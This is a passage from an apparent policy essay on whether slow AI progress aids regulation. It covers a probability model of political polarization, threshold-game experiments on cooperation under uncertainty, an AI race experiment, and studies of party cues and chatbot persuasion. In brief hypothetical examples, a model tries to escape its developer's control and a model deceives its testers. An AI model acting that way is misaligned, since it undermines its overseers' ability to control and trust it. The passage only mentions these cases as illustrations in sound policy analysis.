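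The first step was still incomplete for AI in early 2026. In *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge*, Sanders and Schneier (2026) saw a political divide forming around President Trump's order against state AI laws but complained that few leaders had taken a strong stand. One reason may be that AI splits each party, as Saunders argues in *AIPolitics 18*. Politicians may also see little to gain from a fight, since *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* found that political messages about AI's economic effects reduced polarization and made people less willing to mobilize in several countries. Both obstacles could be temporary. Desegregation, for example, divided the Democrats for years before it divided them from the Republicans.

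### A model with two rates

A simple model with invented numbers helps separate the claim that time brings polarization from the claim that time makes governance worse. Suppose AI starts as a bipartisan issue with no safety law. Each year there is a 15% chance that a law passes. If none passes, there is a 10% chance that the issue polarizes. If it does, the chance of a law falls to 3% a year from the following year.

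In the first year, a law passes with probability 0.15, the issue polarizes without a law with probability 0.85 × 0.10 = 0.085, and it stays open with probability 0.765. After n years:

- the chance that the issue is still open is 0.765ⁿ;
- the chance of polarized deadlock is 0.085 × (0.97ⁿ − 0.765ⁿ) ÷ 0.205;
- the chance that a law exists is whatever remains.

The last column of the table uses a harsher version of the model, explained below, in which laws can be lost.

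| Years | Law exists | Polarized, no law | Still open | Law exists, if laws can be lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 36% | 19% | 45% | 36% |
| 5 | 49% | 25% | 26% | 46% |
| 10 | 65% | 28% | 7% | 50% |
| 20 | 77% | 22% | under 1% | 31% |

Going from three years to ten raises the chance of a law from 36% to 65% and the chance of deadlock from 19% to 28%. An optimist and a pessimist could each quote one of these pairs and be right. (Deadlock peaks in the ninth year and then slowly declines, as the occasional law gets through.)

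Polarization reduces the benefit of extra time in this model. If the issue could never polarize, the chance of a law would be 3 points higher after three years, at 39%, and 15 points higher after ten, at 80%. Raising the yearly chance of polarizing from 10% to 30% lowers the ten-year figure from 65% to 50%. But for any choice of rates, the chance of a law never falls as time passes, because nothing in the basic model can remove a law.

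For extra time to do harm, the pessimist's model has to include a way to lose laws. In the harsher version, an issue can polarize after a law has passed, again with a 10% chance each year. Once it has, opponents have a 20% chance each year of repealing or gutting the law, after which a new one again has a 3% chance of passing each year. Under these assumptions, the chance that a law is in force peaks at 51% in the eighth year and falls to 31% by the twentieth, which is lower than after three years. In the long run it approaches 0.03 ÷ (0.03 + 0.20), or about 13%. A country in this position is better off if dangerous AI arrives after eight years than after three or twenty.

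The result depends heavily on the 20% figure. If losing a law is as hard as passing one on a polarized issue, with a 3% chance each year, the chance that a law is in force is 62% after ten years and starts to fall only after about the fifteenth. An American statute is probably closer to this case, because repeal has to get past the same veto points as passage. Opponents can more easily cut an agency's budget or appoint someone who won't enforce the rules, but these methods usually leave a law that a later government can revive. Executive orders are much more fragile, because the next president can drop them. The Miller Center's *The Continuing Necessity for Bipartisanship* says that polarization weakens recent presidents in Congress and tempts them to act alone, though courts often block what they do. Polarization may therefore also push AI policy out of statutes and into executive orders.

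The rates wouldn't stay constant, either, because both the pressure for a law and the temptation to fight over it should rise as AI becomes more important. A law that passes may still be useless. In *Seductive Salience* (2026), Leicht argues that once AI becomes a leading issue, policy will follow the public's mood about prices and jobs more than the merits of any proposal. People may blame AI for unemployment that has other causes, and politicians will tie it to whatever they were already campaigning on. Even the optimist's 65% would then include some badly aimed laws.

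### Can party conflict produce better laws?

Party competition can strengthen safety legislation, as it probably did with the Clean Air Act of 1970. President Richard Nixon, a Republican, and Senator Edmund Muskie, a Democrat who was likely to run against him in 1972, both wanted credit for cleaning up the environment. When activists accused Muskie of being too soft on polluters, he responded with a much tougher bill, which required cuts of about 90% in the main pollutants from new cars within a few years. The Senate passed its version 73–0, and Nixon signed the final law on the last day of 1970.

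But Nixon and Muskie were competing to provide the same thing. When an issue polarizes, one party gains by promising more regulation and the other by promising less. Competition over AI could resemble that of 1970 if voters in both parties want protection and neither party has much of a lead on the issue. People who expect polarization argue that this situation doesn't last, as it didn't for climate change. Congress passed the Clean Air Act while both parties wanted it, and it is still in force after decades of partisan conflict over the environment, although administrations have differed greatly in how strictly they apply it. That is evidence that such laws are rarely repealed, which is a reason to pass them early.

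A better argument for party conflict is that it gives voters a choice. Carmines and Stimson point out that before the parties separated on desegregation, voters who cared about it had no coherent way to express that by choosing a party. Conflict may also help the public keep track of what the government is doing. According to the "thermostatic" model of opinion, people want less of a policy when the government supplies more of it, and more when it supplies less. Coggins, Stimson and colleagues (2018) found in *Beyond the Thermostat* that opinion responds this way on issues where the parties regularly take opposing positions, but not on nonpartisan ones. If AI stays nonpartisan, voters might not notice if regulation fell far behind the technology.

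I think this argument is right about accountability, but it does little to show that a law would pass in time. Voters need several elections to learn which party stands for what and to reward one of them, and the winner still has to get a law through Congress. That delay may be acceptable on an issue that will be around for fifty years, but it is a serious drawback if the takeoff lasts only five.

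A majority that wins on the issue could legislate without the other party. American majorities sometimes do this, but less often than their rhetoric suggests. Curry and Lee (2019), in *Non-Party Government*, examined laws enacted from 1973 to 2016 and found that in every Congress, new laws had on average the support of more than 71% of the minority party in the House. Landmark laws averaged 66%. Curry and Lee also compiled 254 priorities that congressional majorities had set since 1985. The majority got most of what it wanted on 20% of them and nothing on 49%, and the failure rate rose as the parties became more united. When majorities succeeded, they usually had the support of most of the minority party in at least one chamber.

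Given these figures, the model's 3% could be too low for an issue that a majority party makes a priority. Success on 20% of priorities in each two-year Congress is a bit over 10% a year. Using a flat 10% instead would raise the chance of a law after ten years from 65% to 76%. But 10% is generous, because an AI bill would first have to reach the top of the agenda, ahead of taxes and health care. Most of the successes also had help from the minority, which a polarized AI bill might not get. The main exceptions in the data are 1993–94 and 2009–10, when Democrats held the presidency and both chambers. Waiting for another such period is a poor plan for a technology that changes every few months. Parliamentary systems are different. A British government with a solid majority can usually pass its bills over the opposition's objections, so polarization there threatens a law's survival more than its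 passage.

The remaining objection is that an issue nobody fights over gets no attention, so legislators leave it alone. In 2021 the newsletter Slow Boring argued nearly the reverse with its theory of "Secret Congress", which holds that Congress passes bipartisan bills because the public isn't watching. The minority expects the passage of a famous bill to help the president, and members who vote for it risk a primary challenge. Nobody regards an obscure bill as a win for the other side. The newsletter's examples include a $305 billion infrastructure act under Barack Obama and, under Donald Trump, tougher rules on money laundering and $35 billion for clean energy research. The clean energy money passed without anyone calling it a climate bill, though it was a large piece of climate policy.

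Brown Political Review's *The Allure of Hidden Bipartisanship* casts doubt on whether the bills passed because they were obscure. Perhaps uncontroversial bills attract little coverage and would have passed anyway. The 2021 infrastructure law received enormous attention and still won a bipartisan majority in the Senate. The list of successes also leaves out the obscure bills that died because nobody cared, as the objection predicts.

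Quiet lawmaking seems most promising for technical rules that few voters have a view on, such as requirements to test frontier models or report incidents. It seems much less promising for rules that would cost a powerful industry a lot of money, because the industry will notice even if the public doesn't. Leicht, who favours keeping frontier safety out of public debate for as long as possible, accepts that some policies, such as large-scale redistribution to people who lose their jobs, will never pass without public pressure. Leicht also admits that if AI companies oppose every compromise, advocates of regulation have good reason to draw as much public attention to the issue as they can.

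## Experiments on cooperation and attention when a danger grows slowly

The hopeful case for gradual progress rests on the assumptions that people will get better at cooperating while little is at stake and that they will keep noticing the danger as it grows. Experiments can't reproduce an AI takeoff, but researchers have tested parts of both assumptions, mostly by having students play games for small sums of money and by studying how people react to a warming climate.

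### Raising the stakes in steps

In one experiment, small groups coordinated best at high stakes when the stakes had risen gradually. The groups played a game in which a project pays off only if everyone contributes. Anyone who contributes loses out if someone else doesn't, so each player's best choice depends on what they expect the others to do. Economists randomly assigned some groups to play for high stakes from the start, some to play for low stakes and then jump to high ones, and some to move up little by little.

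The results fit a model in which players learn what to expect from one another. Someone who has just seen everyone contribute a modest sum has good reason to expect them to contribute slightly more next time, but less reason to expect ten times as much.

This result gives some hope that gradual progress will help. AI companies that start by sharing incident reports, which requires little sacrifice, may find it easier to agree later to delay a profitable model. But if the early agreements fail, the companies will have learned to expect cheating by the time larger sacrifices are needed. Also, no player in the game profits when the project fails, whereas an AI company may win customers by ignoring an agreement that its competitors keep.

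### Why a vague threshold undermines cooperation

Other games involve a disaster that can strike if a group does too little to prevent it. In the collective-risk game, which the biologist Manfred Milinski and colleagues introduced in 2008, players must jointly pay a target sum or risk losing whatever they have kept. Half of the groups reached the target when missing it carried a 90% chance of losing everything, but groups generally failed when the chance was 50% or lower.

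Whether a group gains by cooperating depends on the odds of disaster. In a more recent version of the game, from *AI Persuasive Framing in Collective Dilemmas* (2026), each player has 10 tokens and the group must give an average of 6 each to prevent a fictional flood. If it falls short, there is an 80% chance that everyone loses their remaining tokens. Players who all give 6 keep 4 each, while players who all give nothing have a 20% chance of keeping 10, which is worth 2 on average. If the chance of a flood were 50%, giving nothing would be worth 5 on average, and the group would do better not to contribute.

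The players in these games know how much is enough to prevent a catastrophe, but nobody knows this for AI, because it is unclear how capable a system must be, or how careless its developers, before a catastrophe becomes possible. *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) tested the effect of this kind of uncertainty on 400 students in Germany, who played in groups of ten.

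Each student could contribute up to ten chips costing €0.10 each and up to ten costing €1 each. Each contributed chip paid every one of the ten players €0.05. If the group's total fell short of a threshold, every player lost €15. In one version, the threshold was 150 chips. In another, it was set by spinning a wheel after everyone had contributed, with every value from 100 to 200 equally likely.

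If the threshold is known to be 150 chips and nine players have given 15 each, or 135 in total, the tenth can reach it by giving ten cheap chips and five expensive ones, for €6. The tenth player gets €0.75 back for those chips and avoids a loss of €15, so contributing leaves them €9.75 better off.

With the wheel, the same 15 chips only reduce the chance of disaster from 65% to 50%. That is worth 15% of €15, or €2.25. Adding the €0.75 makes €3, half of what the chips cost.

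The group could still make itself completely safe if everyone gave all 20 chips, which would leave each player €14 better off than if nobody gave anything. The last two rows of the table show why self-interested players wouldn't keep to that plan.

| Threshold | Others give | Player considers giving | Cost | Expected benefit to that player | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | 135 | 15 chips | €6.00 | €15.75 | +€9.75 |
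| 100 to 200 | 135 | 15 chips | €6.00 | €3.00 | −€3.00 |
| 100 to 200 | 180 | 10 expensive chips on top of 10 cheap ones | €10.00 | €2.00 | −€8.00 |
| 100 to 200 | 90 | 10 cheap chips | €1.00 | €0.50 | −€0.50 |

If the others give everything, a player gains by keeping the expensive chips. But if all ten players keep theirs, the total is 100 and disaster is certain, so even the cheap chips are no longer worth giving.

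The students gave more than this, but still too little to prevent disaster when the threshold was vague. With a known threshold, eight of ten groups avoided the disaster, and the other two failed because a single player in each gave far less than promised. With the vague threshold, nine of ten groups gave so little that disaster was certain, the tenth only cut the risk to 93%, and all ten suffered the loss. Groups gave 151 chips on average with the known threshold and 77 with the vague one. Players had announced non-binding pledges beforehand, and 98% of them gave at least what they had pledged when they knew the threshold, compared with 18% when they didn't.

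Uncertainty about the size of the loss did not harm cooperation. When the wheel set the loss between €10 and €20 while the threshold stayed at 150, all ten groups avoided disaster. But even the smallest possible loss exceeded the cost of preventing it, whereas people who argue about AI risk often disagree about whether the loss would be worth preventing at all.

### How much certainty is enough?

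One hope for gradual progress is that experience with weaker systems will show more precisely where the danger begins. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) calculated how precise that knowledge must be in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*. An expensive chip costs €1 and pays its giver back €0.05, a net cost of €0.95. If the possible thresholds span w chips, one more chip reduces the giver's expected loss by €15 ÷ w. Contributing is therefore worthwhile only if w is at most 15 ÷ 0.95, about 15.8 chips.

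They tested this prediction on 500 students, keeping the average threshold at 150. With a range of 145 to 155, four of ten groups made themselves completely safe and the other six had at least a 30% chance of escaping. With a range of 140 to 160, every group suffered the disaster, so narrowing the range from 100 chips to 20 would remove four fifths of the uncertainty without saving any group. Several years of AI incidents could likewise teach scientists a lot and still give companies and governments too little reason to hold back. Barrett and Dannenberg add that warning signs of a climate tipping point may come too late to act on or turn out to be false alarms.

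The dividing line depends on the size of the loss, though. If the loss were €150 instead of €15, the line would be at a width of about 158 chips, so even the range from 100 to 200 would be narrow enough. A government that believes an AI catastrophe would destroy its own country therefore has reason to be careful even if it knows only roughly where the danger lies. It has much less reason if it expects something like a bad industrial accident.

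A separate comparison in Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *Negotiating to Avoid “Gradual” versus “Dangerous” Climate Change*, included a game with no threshold at all, in which doing less simply brought smaller benefits. Groups gave 49 chips on average, compared with 77 when they faced a vague threshold and 151 when they faced a known one. So a warning about a cliff edge somewhere ahead did make people try harder, but still not hard enough to avoid it. (The figures for the two threshold games match those from 2012, so they probably come from the same groups and don't amount to a replication.)

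"Gradual" in that title refers to harm that builds up bit by bit, not to how long people have to respond. All these students made a single round of real decisions after some practice. The experiments therefore show how people handle different kinds of danger, but not whether watching the danger approach for ten years would change their behaviour.

The players also had no political parties, and they all accepted the experimenters' account of the danger. Suppose the threshold is 150 but three of the ten players think the danger is a hoax and give nothing. The other seven have only 140 chips between them, so the disaster is certain even if they give everything. Polarization could therefore do as much damage as scientific uncertainty, even if scientists knew exactly where the threshold was. Unlike the players, a national government can force doubters to comply with a safety law, but it first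 has to win the votes to pass one. The games are a closer match for companies or countries that nobody can compel.

### When a rival gains from the danger

Players in a threshold game can save money by contributing less, but they aren't racing each other. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) added competition by pairing up 338 people online, each playing a company racing to develop a technology. In every round, a safe choice moved a player forward one step, while an unsafe choice moved them one and a half steps and paid more. The race ended at random after at least five rounds, and the player in front won a large prize.

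Winners who had made unsafe choices could then lose everything. The chance of this was the share of rounds they had played unsafely, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. With a maximum of 90%, a winner who had been unsafe in a third of the rounds had a 30% chance of losing everything.

The researchers found no difference in how careful players were with a maximum of 60% and one of 90%, although they had predicted more care at 90%. The rival's last move predicted a player's choice, but the player's general appetite for risk did not. For a player who had just played safely and was level with the rival, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 80% higher if the rival had just made one. Players who had fallen behind were also more inclined to take risks, although the statistical support for this was weaker.

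If AI companies behave like the players, seeing a competitor cut corners may change their conduct more than better evidence that their products are dangerous. But the findings about rivals come from unplanned analyses and don't establish cause and effect. The risk in the game also fell only on the player who took it, whereas an AI accident could hurt millions of people outside the race. Because the rules stayed the same throughout, the experiment can't show whether companies would race less if the danger grew more slowly.

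In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had AI language models play the same race with two to five players. The seven models behaved very differently from one another, and adding competitors had no consistent effect. Some models could recite the rules but lost track of the state of the race or miscalculated their expected winnings, and giving them the correct arithmetic could change their next move. These problems make the models poor stand-ins for company executives, at least for now.

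### How quickly people stop noticing

Cooperation over a slow danger also requires people to keep paying attention to it. The best evidence on whether they do comes from outside the laboratory. *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception* (Moore, Obradovich and colleagues, 2019) analysed 2.18 billion Twitter posts from the continental United States between 2014 and 2016. The study compared how often people in each county mentioned the weather each week with how unusual the temperature was for that place and time of year.

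People posted more about unusual temperatures only while those temperatures were new to them. After about five years of unusually cold weather in a cold season, they no longer commented more on the cold, and the effect of unusual heat seemed to fade even faster. They appeared to base their sense of normal weather mainly on the period between two and eight years earlier. Yet their other posts remained just as gloomy in extreme temperatures, so they had stopped remarking on the weather without getting used to it.

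A baseline that moves like this can hide a large change. Suppose a town warms by 0.05°C a year and its residents compare each summer with the one five years before. Each summer will seem only 0.25°C hotter than normal, even after the town has warmed by 2°C over 40 years.

AI is harder to overlook because it changes much faster. If its abilities doubled every year, someone comparing today's systems with those of five years ago would see a 32-fold improvement. But people might stop noticing harm that recurs at a steady rate, such as AI-assisted fraud or small accidents involving AI agents. Institutions are supposed to learn from these failures during a slow takeoff, but they may face little public pressure to do so once the failures seem normal.

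Record-breaking weather can still get people's attention, but it may not change anyone's mind about the cause. In a survey of 1,605 people, *Record-breaking heat days disproportionately influence heat perceptions* found that people in areas with more record-breaking hot days were more likely to think excessive heat had been worse in 2022 than in earlier years. They were not detectably more likely to believe in climate change.

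The way people learn about a trend also affects how serious it seems. In *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change* (2025), people saw the history of a fictional town as either a chart of winter temperatures or a record of whether its lake had frozen each year. The two trends were equally strong, but according to *Informing the Boiling Frog*, people who saw the lake record thought climate change had affected the town more. They even thought the temperature had changed more, although they had seen no temperatures.

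*Publications in Perceived impact of climate change by NOMIS researchers* (NOMIS Foundation, 2025) reports a difference of 0.40 standard deviations across 799 participants. If the ratings followed a bell curve, a typical viewer of the lake record would have rated the impact higher than about two thirds of those who saw temperatures. In a follow-up experiment with around 400 people, viewers of yes-or-no data were more likely to see a sudden shift, and agreed more about when it had happened, even though the underlying change was gradual. This may explain the higher ratings.

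An AI regulator could use this by reporting whether each new model can take control of a simulated water plant, along with its average score on a set of security tests. The public would probably find the yes-or-no result more alarming than the score, but it could also make steady progress look like a sudden crisis. The lake experiments didn't test whether people who see a problem as more serious do anything about it.

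## Experiments on how political messages change opinions about AI

Most voters will hear about the dangers of AI from politicians and the news, not from regulators' test results. Their opinions may depend on both what a message says and who seems to be behind it. Experimenters can separate the two by changing one and keeping the other fixed.

For *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Giacomo Battiston and four colleagues surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and early November 2024. They randomly assigned people to read no speech or one of three short speeches by an invented politician, which differed only in content. In the optimistic speech, the politician predicted higher productivity and new jobs and promised to promote automation and AI. In the pessimistic speech, the politician predicted job losses and lower wages and promised to protect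 workers. The balanced speech combined both predictions and both promises. People who read a speech had to answer questions about it correctly before they could continue.

Participants then said whether politicians should intervene on automation and AI, and whether they would sign one of three online petitions, each matching one of the speeches. The first column of figures shows the answers of people who read no speech. The other columns show how many percentage points each speech changed those answers by.

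| | No speech | Optimistic speech | Balanced speech | Pessimistic speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wants politicians to intervene | 64% | −2.6 | +4.0 | +6.7 |
| Would sign any petition | 45% | −3.0 | −3.5 | +0.8 |
| Would sign the optimistic petition | 12% | −1.3 | −3.4 | −0.9 |
| Would sign the balanced petition | 16% | +0.6 | +1.3 | +0.8 |
| Would sign the pessimistic petition | 17% | −2.3 | −1.4 | +0.9 |

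The pessimistic speech had the largest effect on demand for government action. It also made people 12.1 points more likely to mention job losses when they explained their answer. The 2.6-point drop in demand after the optimistic speech is much less certain. It came mostly from the United States, where demand fell by 5.7 points, while demand did not fall in Italy.

The speeches had less clear effects on people's views of particular policies. All three, even the optimistic one, slightly raised support for redistribution, education and tougher rules for big technology companies. A speech could apparently persuade people that the government should act without winning them over to a particular policy.

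The petition results are weaker than the paper's subtitle, *Politicizing AI Reduces Mobilization Potential*, suggests. The optimistic and balanced speeches made people less willing to sign any petition, but the pessimistic speech, the one closest to a call for regulation, had no detectable effect. When each country was analyzed separately, the drop was statistically clear only in the United States, at about 5 points for each of the two speeches. Only 320 people actually signed a petition on the website, and 52% of them chose the balanced one.

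The effects on policy opinions also faded within about two months. When the researchers questioned 2,991 of the participants again, they found no remaining differences between those who had read different speeches. In the meantime, Donald Trump had won the American presidential election and Germany's government had collapsed, so people had heard plenty of other political messages.

### Did the speeches reduce polarization?

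Battiston and colleagues conclude that political messages about AI reduce polarization, because the speeches they tested mostly changed the minds of people who had disagreed with them. The optimistic speech lowered demand for intervention among pessimists, while the pessimistic speech raised concern about jobs mainly among optimists. The responses of left-wing and right-wing participants did not differ significantly.

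The study's measure of polarization is 4 × O × P, where O is the share of signers who choose the optimistic petition and P is the share who choose the pessimistic one. The result is 1 if the signers split evenly between those two petitions, and 0 if either has no supporters. Of every 100 people who read no speech, 45 would sign a petition, with 12 choosing the optimistic one and 17 the pessimistic one. That gives 4 × (12/45) × (17/45), or about 0.40. After the balanced speech, the result is about 0.31.

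Most of this fall came from people no longer signing any petition. The balanced petition's support rose only from 16% to 17.3% of participants, which could easily be due to chance. Its share of signers rose from about 36% to 42%, mainly because fewer people signed the other two. Some supporters of the optimistic petition may have become more moderate, but others may have decided not to sign anything. The researchers' own estimate of polarization rose slightly after the pessimistic speech.

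Their measure also ignores party affiliation. Suppose that in two countries 20% of signers choose the optimistic petition, 30% the pessimistic one and 50% the balanced one. The measure gives both countries a polarization score of 0.24. But if every optimist in one country belongs to Party A and every pessimist to Party B, a safety bill in that country faces a party divide that the score doesn't reflect.

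The invented politician had no party either, and readers didn't guess one. Asked whether the survey had a political slant, 84% of participants said no, and the rest split evenly between left and right whichever speech they had read. Leaving out the party was a sensible way to isolate the effect of the arguments. But people who worry that AI will be politicized usually mean that the parties will take opposite sides, and no party took a side in this experiment. It supports the narrower conclusion that a politician can talk about AI and jobs without dividing left and right, as long as voters don't know the politician's party.

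The speeches were also about work, and the nine policies that participants could choose from included a robot tax and a minimum wage but not safety tests for frontier models. Warnings of a catastrophe could have different effects. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) argues from psychology and opinion research that talking directly about extinction may be a poor way to mobilize the public, and finds little strong evidence that well-publicized warnings have increased public interest in regulation. If this is right, a speech about catastrophe might move fewer people than one about jobs, but it is unclear whether it would also divide them more.

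The pessimistic speech did make a few groups more willing to sign the pessimistic petition. Support rose by 7.7 points among people over 65 and by 2.9 points among people in jobs highly exposed to AI. The researchers compared many groups, so some of these differences may be due to chance. But if working in an exposed job does make people more receptive, pessimistic messages should become more effective as gradual progress spreads AI into more jobs over several years.

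### When balanced information divides people

Experiments on nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of billionths of a metre, had a less comforting result. In the 2000s few Americans knew much about it, but those who did tended to like it. Many commentators therefore expected support to grow as more people learned about it. A team led by Yale law professor Dan Kahan tested this on about 1,850 people in *Cultural cognition of the risks and benefits of nanotechnology* (2009), giving some of them balanced information about its risks and benefits.

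The information polarized opinion. According to a research brief from Pew Charitable Trusts (2009), people with individualist and hierarchical values, who tend to trust markets and respect authority, concluded that nanotechnology's benefits outweighed its risks. Those with egalitarian and communitarian values, who are more suspicious of unrestrained business, concluded the opposite. The Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies reported that liberals and conservatives also became more divided. Earlier polls had been misleading because people with individualist and hierarchical values were more likely to have already heard of nanotechnology, so learning about it wasn't necessarily what made them like it.

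*Biased Assimilation, Polarization, and Cultural Credibility* (Braman, Kahan and colleagues, 2008) describes a second experiment by the same team, on about 1,600 Americans in 2007, which varied who made the arguments. Some participants read two short arguments with no named source, one for suspending the development of nanotechnology until scientists knew more about the risks and one for continuing it. After reading both, people who generally worry about environmental risks and people who generally dismiss them were much further apart than similar people who had read neither.

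Other participants read the same arguments from advocates whose values they could recognize. The result depended on how the researchers matched advocates to positions:

- When an individualist defended nanotechnology and an egalitarian attacked it, as people would expect, the cultural divide grew wider.
- When the same advocates swapped positions, the divide reversed. People who would normally have dismissed the risks now took them more seriously than people who would normally have worried.
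- When the advocates' values had no consistent connection to their positions, the divide disappeared.

Only the pairing of advocates with arguments had changed, so the reversal is good evidence that people judged the arguments partly by who made them. Braman and colleagues recommended recruiting experts with varied cultural outlooks to explain the risks, so that the public wouldn't associate one position with one kind of person.

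These experiments seem to conflict with the one on AI and jobs, since arguments without a named source divided people about nanotechnology but not about AI. Battiston and colleagues used similar questions to classify their participants' values. After the pessimistic speech, willingness to sign the pessimistic petition rose by 1.8 points among individualists and 1.9 points among egalitarians, and neither change was statistically distinguishable from zero. (Some people belong to both groups, so this is a weak test.)

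The subject probably explains the difference. Americans had argued for decades about whether industry harms the environment, so an argument about the hidden dangers of a new material fitted that dispute, but unemployment can frighten an individualist as easily as an egalitarian. If this is right, frontier safety could be more divisive than jobs, because it involves experts asking the government to restrict private companies over a danger most people can't see. Arguments about pollution from data centres would fit the environmental dispute even more closely.

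John Gastil, a member of the nanotechnology team, warned that attitudes might divide as they had over nuclear power and climate change, but this hasn't happened. Nanotechnology is now in many ordinary products and isn't a regular subject of party conflict. A division that appears in an experiment may therefore not develop among the public if politicians have no reason to keep raising the issue. They have much more reason to raise AI, given its cost and the number of jobs it may affect.

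### Attaching a party to an AI policy

Values are related to party but not identical to it, so the nanotechnology results are only indirect evidence about Democrats and Republicans. Toscano and Stone (2026) used real party labels in *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*. They surveyed almost 6,200 Americans for the Institute for Family Studies and asked how an AI policy would affect their willingness to vote for a candidate in their district. They randomly varied the candidate's party and which policy the candidate supported: making AI companies liable for harm to children, limiting state AI laws, or speeding up permits for the power plants that supply data centres.

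Trump voters were more inclined to vote for a Republican who supported liability, and Harris voters for a Democrat who did. Trump voters did not always follow their party's leaders on preemption, which means using a federal law or order to override state laws on the same subject. Trump and Republican leaders in Congress supported it, but in the 17 states where Trump had done best, his voters were less inclined to vote for Republican candidates who backed it. In strongly Democratic states, Trump voters favoured such candidates, perhaps because they expected preemption to protect them from laws written by Democrats.

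These results suggest that Trump's support for preemption didn't settle the matter for Republican voters, at least by January 2026. But many of them may not have known his position. People are also bad at predicting what would change their vote, as Toscano and Stone acknowledge. The institute had publicly opposed preemption before running the survey, so an independent replication would be useful. Because the survey measured support for candidates, it can't show whether hearing that a party backs a policy changes what people think of the policy.

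The same survey came close to measuring this. It asked people whether they agreed with quotations about AI from well-known figures, without naming the speakers. It found that 44% agreed with a statement by Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, that AI works against "the working man", and 35% agreed with one by David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, that the government should cut red tape to help American companies win. If half of the participants had seen the names, the difference between the two halves would have shown the effect of the cue.

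An experiment on trade suggests how the parties' positions might affect opinions about AI policy. Ma and Miles (2025) told Americans where each party stood on an invented free trade agreement. Support fell significantly when people learned that their own party opposed it or that the other party supported it. The result may well carry over to rules on testing frontier AI models, because most people know as little about such testing as they do about the details of a trade agreement.

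Evidence from outside experiments also suggests that party supporters resemble their leaders on AI. *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) found that supporters of the Greens in Germany and the Democrats in the United States were the most in favor of several kinds of restriction on what AI systems produce, in line with their parties' rhetoric. But voters may have chosen a party that already shared their views. In *Attitudes toward artificial intelligence (AI) and globalization*, Magistro, Borwein and colleagues presented 6,000 Americans and Canadians with combinations of job losses and price changes, caused either by AI or by companies moving work abroad. People preferred AI to offshoring, and Democrats did so more strongly. So it isn't obvious that Democrats are naturally the anti-AI party, and leaders may still have some influence over which side each party takes.

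### When the chatbot seems to be on the other side

Party cues can also affect how people respond to AI itself. For *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) recruited 2,144 Americans who held at least one belief that most academic economists reject, such as that rent control increases the supply of affordable housing. Each participant discussed one of these beliefs with ChatGPT, which had instructions to change their mind without making anything up.

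Before the conversation, the researchers randomly assigned participants to one of four groups. The first saw no warning, and the second read that AI systems can be biased, without being told in which direction. The third read that ChatGPT's training data might bias it against their own political side. The fourth read the same warning along with true details about Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Republicans learned that Altman had donated to Joe Biden's re-election and had once compared Trump to Hitler, and saw a photograph of him with the Democrat Nancy Pelosi. Democrats learned that Altman had given $1 million to Trump's inaugural fund, and saw a photograph of him with Trump.

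The researchers measured how strongly people held the belief on a scale from 0 to 4, before and after the conversation.

| Warning before the conversation | Average fall in belief | Loss of persuasive effect |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.20 | – |
| Biased against the participant's side | 0.93 | 23% |
| The same, with details about Altman | 0.86 | 28% |

The general warning about bias made no detectable difference. People discounted what ChatGPT told them only when they thought it favoured their opponents. People who saw the strongest warning were less likely to completely reverse their view (22%, compared with 34% of those who saw no warning). They also wrote more and argued more, as people often do when they feel that their side is under attack. The effect did not differ significantly between Democrats and Republicans, or between strong and weak partisans.

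Each participant had only one conversation, about economics, so the results don't directly show how people would respond to evidence about AI safety. But official warnings could plausibly become less persuasive in the same way. If a government institute reports that a new model tried to escape its developer's control, voters who see the institute as belonging to the other party may focus on finding flaws in the report. Still, ChatGPT kept about 72% of its persuasive effect even after the strongest warning, so people who distrusted the source still responded to good arguments.

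Opponents of OpenAI can also easily find true facts to put off almost any audience, because Altman has given money to politicians in both parties. During the experiment, in December 2025 and early January 2026, most people who saw no warning didn't yet have a strong opinion about ChatGPT's political leanings. Republicans were somewhat more likely than Democrats to think it was biased against them.

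### Arguments and cues during gradual progress

An argument gives people a reason to believe something about AI, such as evidence that a model deceived its testers, while a party cue shows them which side believes it. One way to separate their effects is to have a Democrat and a Republican read out each other's speeches. An audience responding to the arguments will react to each speech as before, whereas one responding to party cues will react according to who is speaking. The nanotechnology audience responded mostly to the speakers.

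The two can affect public opinion very differently. Suppose that 64% of each party's supporters want the government to act on AI, and that a good argument adds 6.7 points in both parties, as the pessimistic speech did on average. Support rises to about 71% with no gap between the parties. Then suppose one party's leaders come out against action and their supporters shift by 15 points, about as much as Danish voters did when their parties reversed position on welfare. Support in that party falls to about 56%. The national average is then about 63%, almost exactly where it started, but there is now a 15-point gap. (This is only an illustration, because the figures come from different countries and different questions.)

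Gradual progress produces many arguments, especially early on, when AI systems fail in new ways and few politicians have taken a position. *How new issues become polarized* links the early bipartisan support for AI policy in American legislatures partly to the absence of established party cues. But politicians can send a cue without any new evidence, by voting on a bill, attacking an opponent or accepting a donation from an AI company. Once voters know where the parties stand, they also tend to associate new evidence with a party, because they notice which side is publicizing it. Cues are therefore likely to become more common relative to arguments over a takeoff of several years. A fast takeoff would leave less time for both, and a cue could reach voters before most of the evidence did.

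More political cues don't necessarily increase polarization. When Hawley attacks AI companies and Trump supports them, Republicans get conflicting cues from their own party. This resembles the nanotechnology experiment in which the divide disappeared when advocates' values had no consistent connection to their positions. Supporters of a safety law have good reason to find prominent sponsors in both parties while the cues are still mixed, because the same arguments will probably persuade fewer people once each party has a settled position.

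## What opinion polls show about the party gap on AI

Experiments suggest that party cues could divide Americans over AI. The existing gap between Democrats and Republicans depends heavily on the poll question. In polls from 2025 and 2026, the gap ranged from 1 point on whether people were more concerned than excited about AI to 68 points on whether they disapproved of Donald Trump's handling of it.

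### Worry about AI

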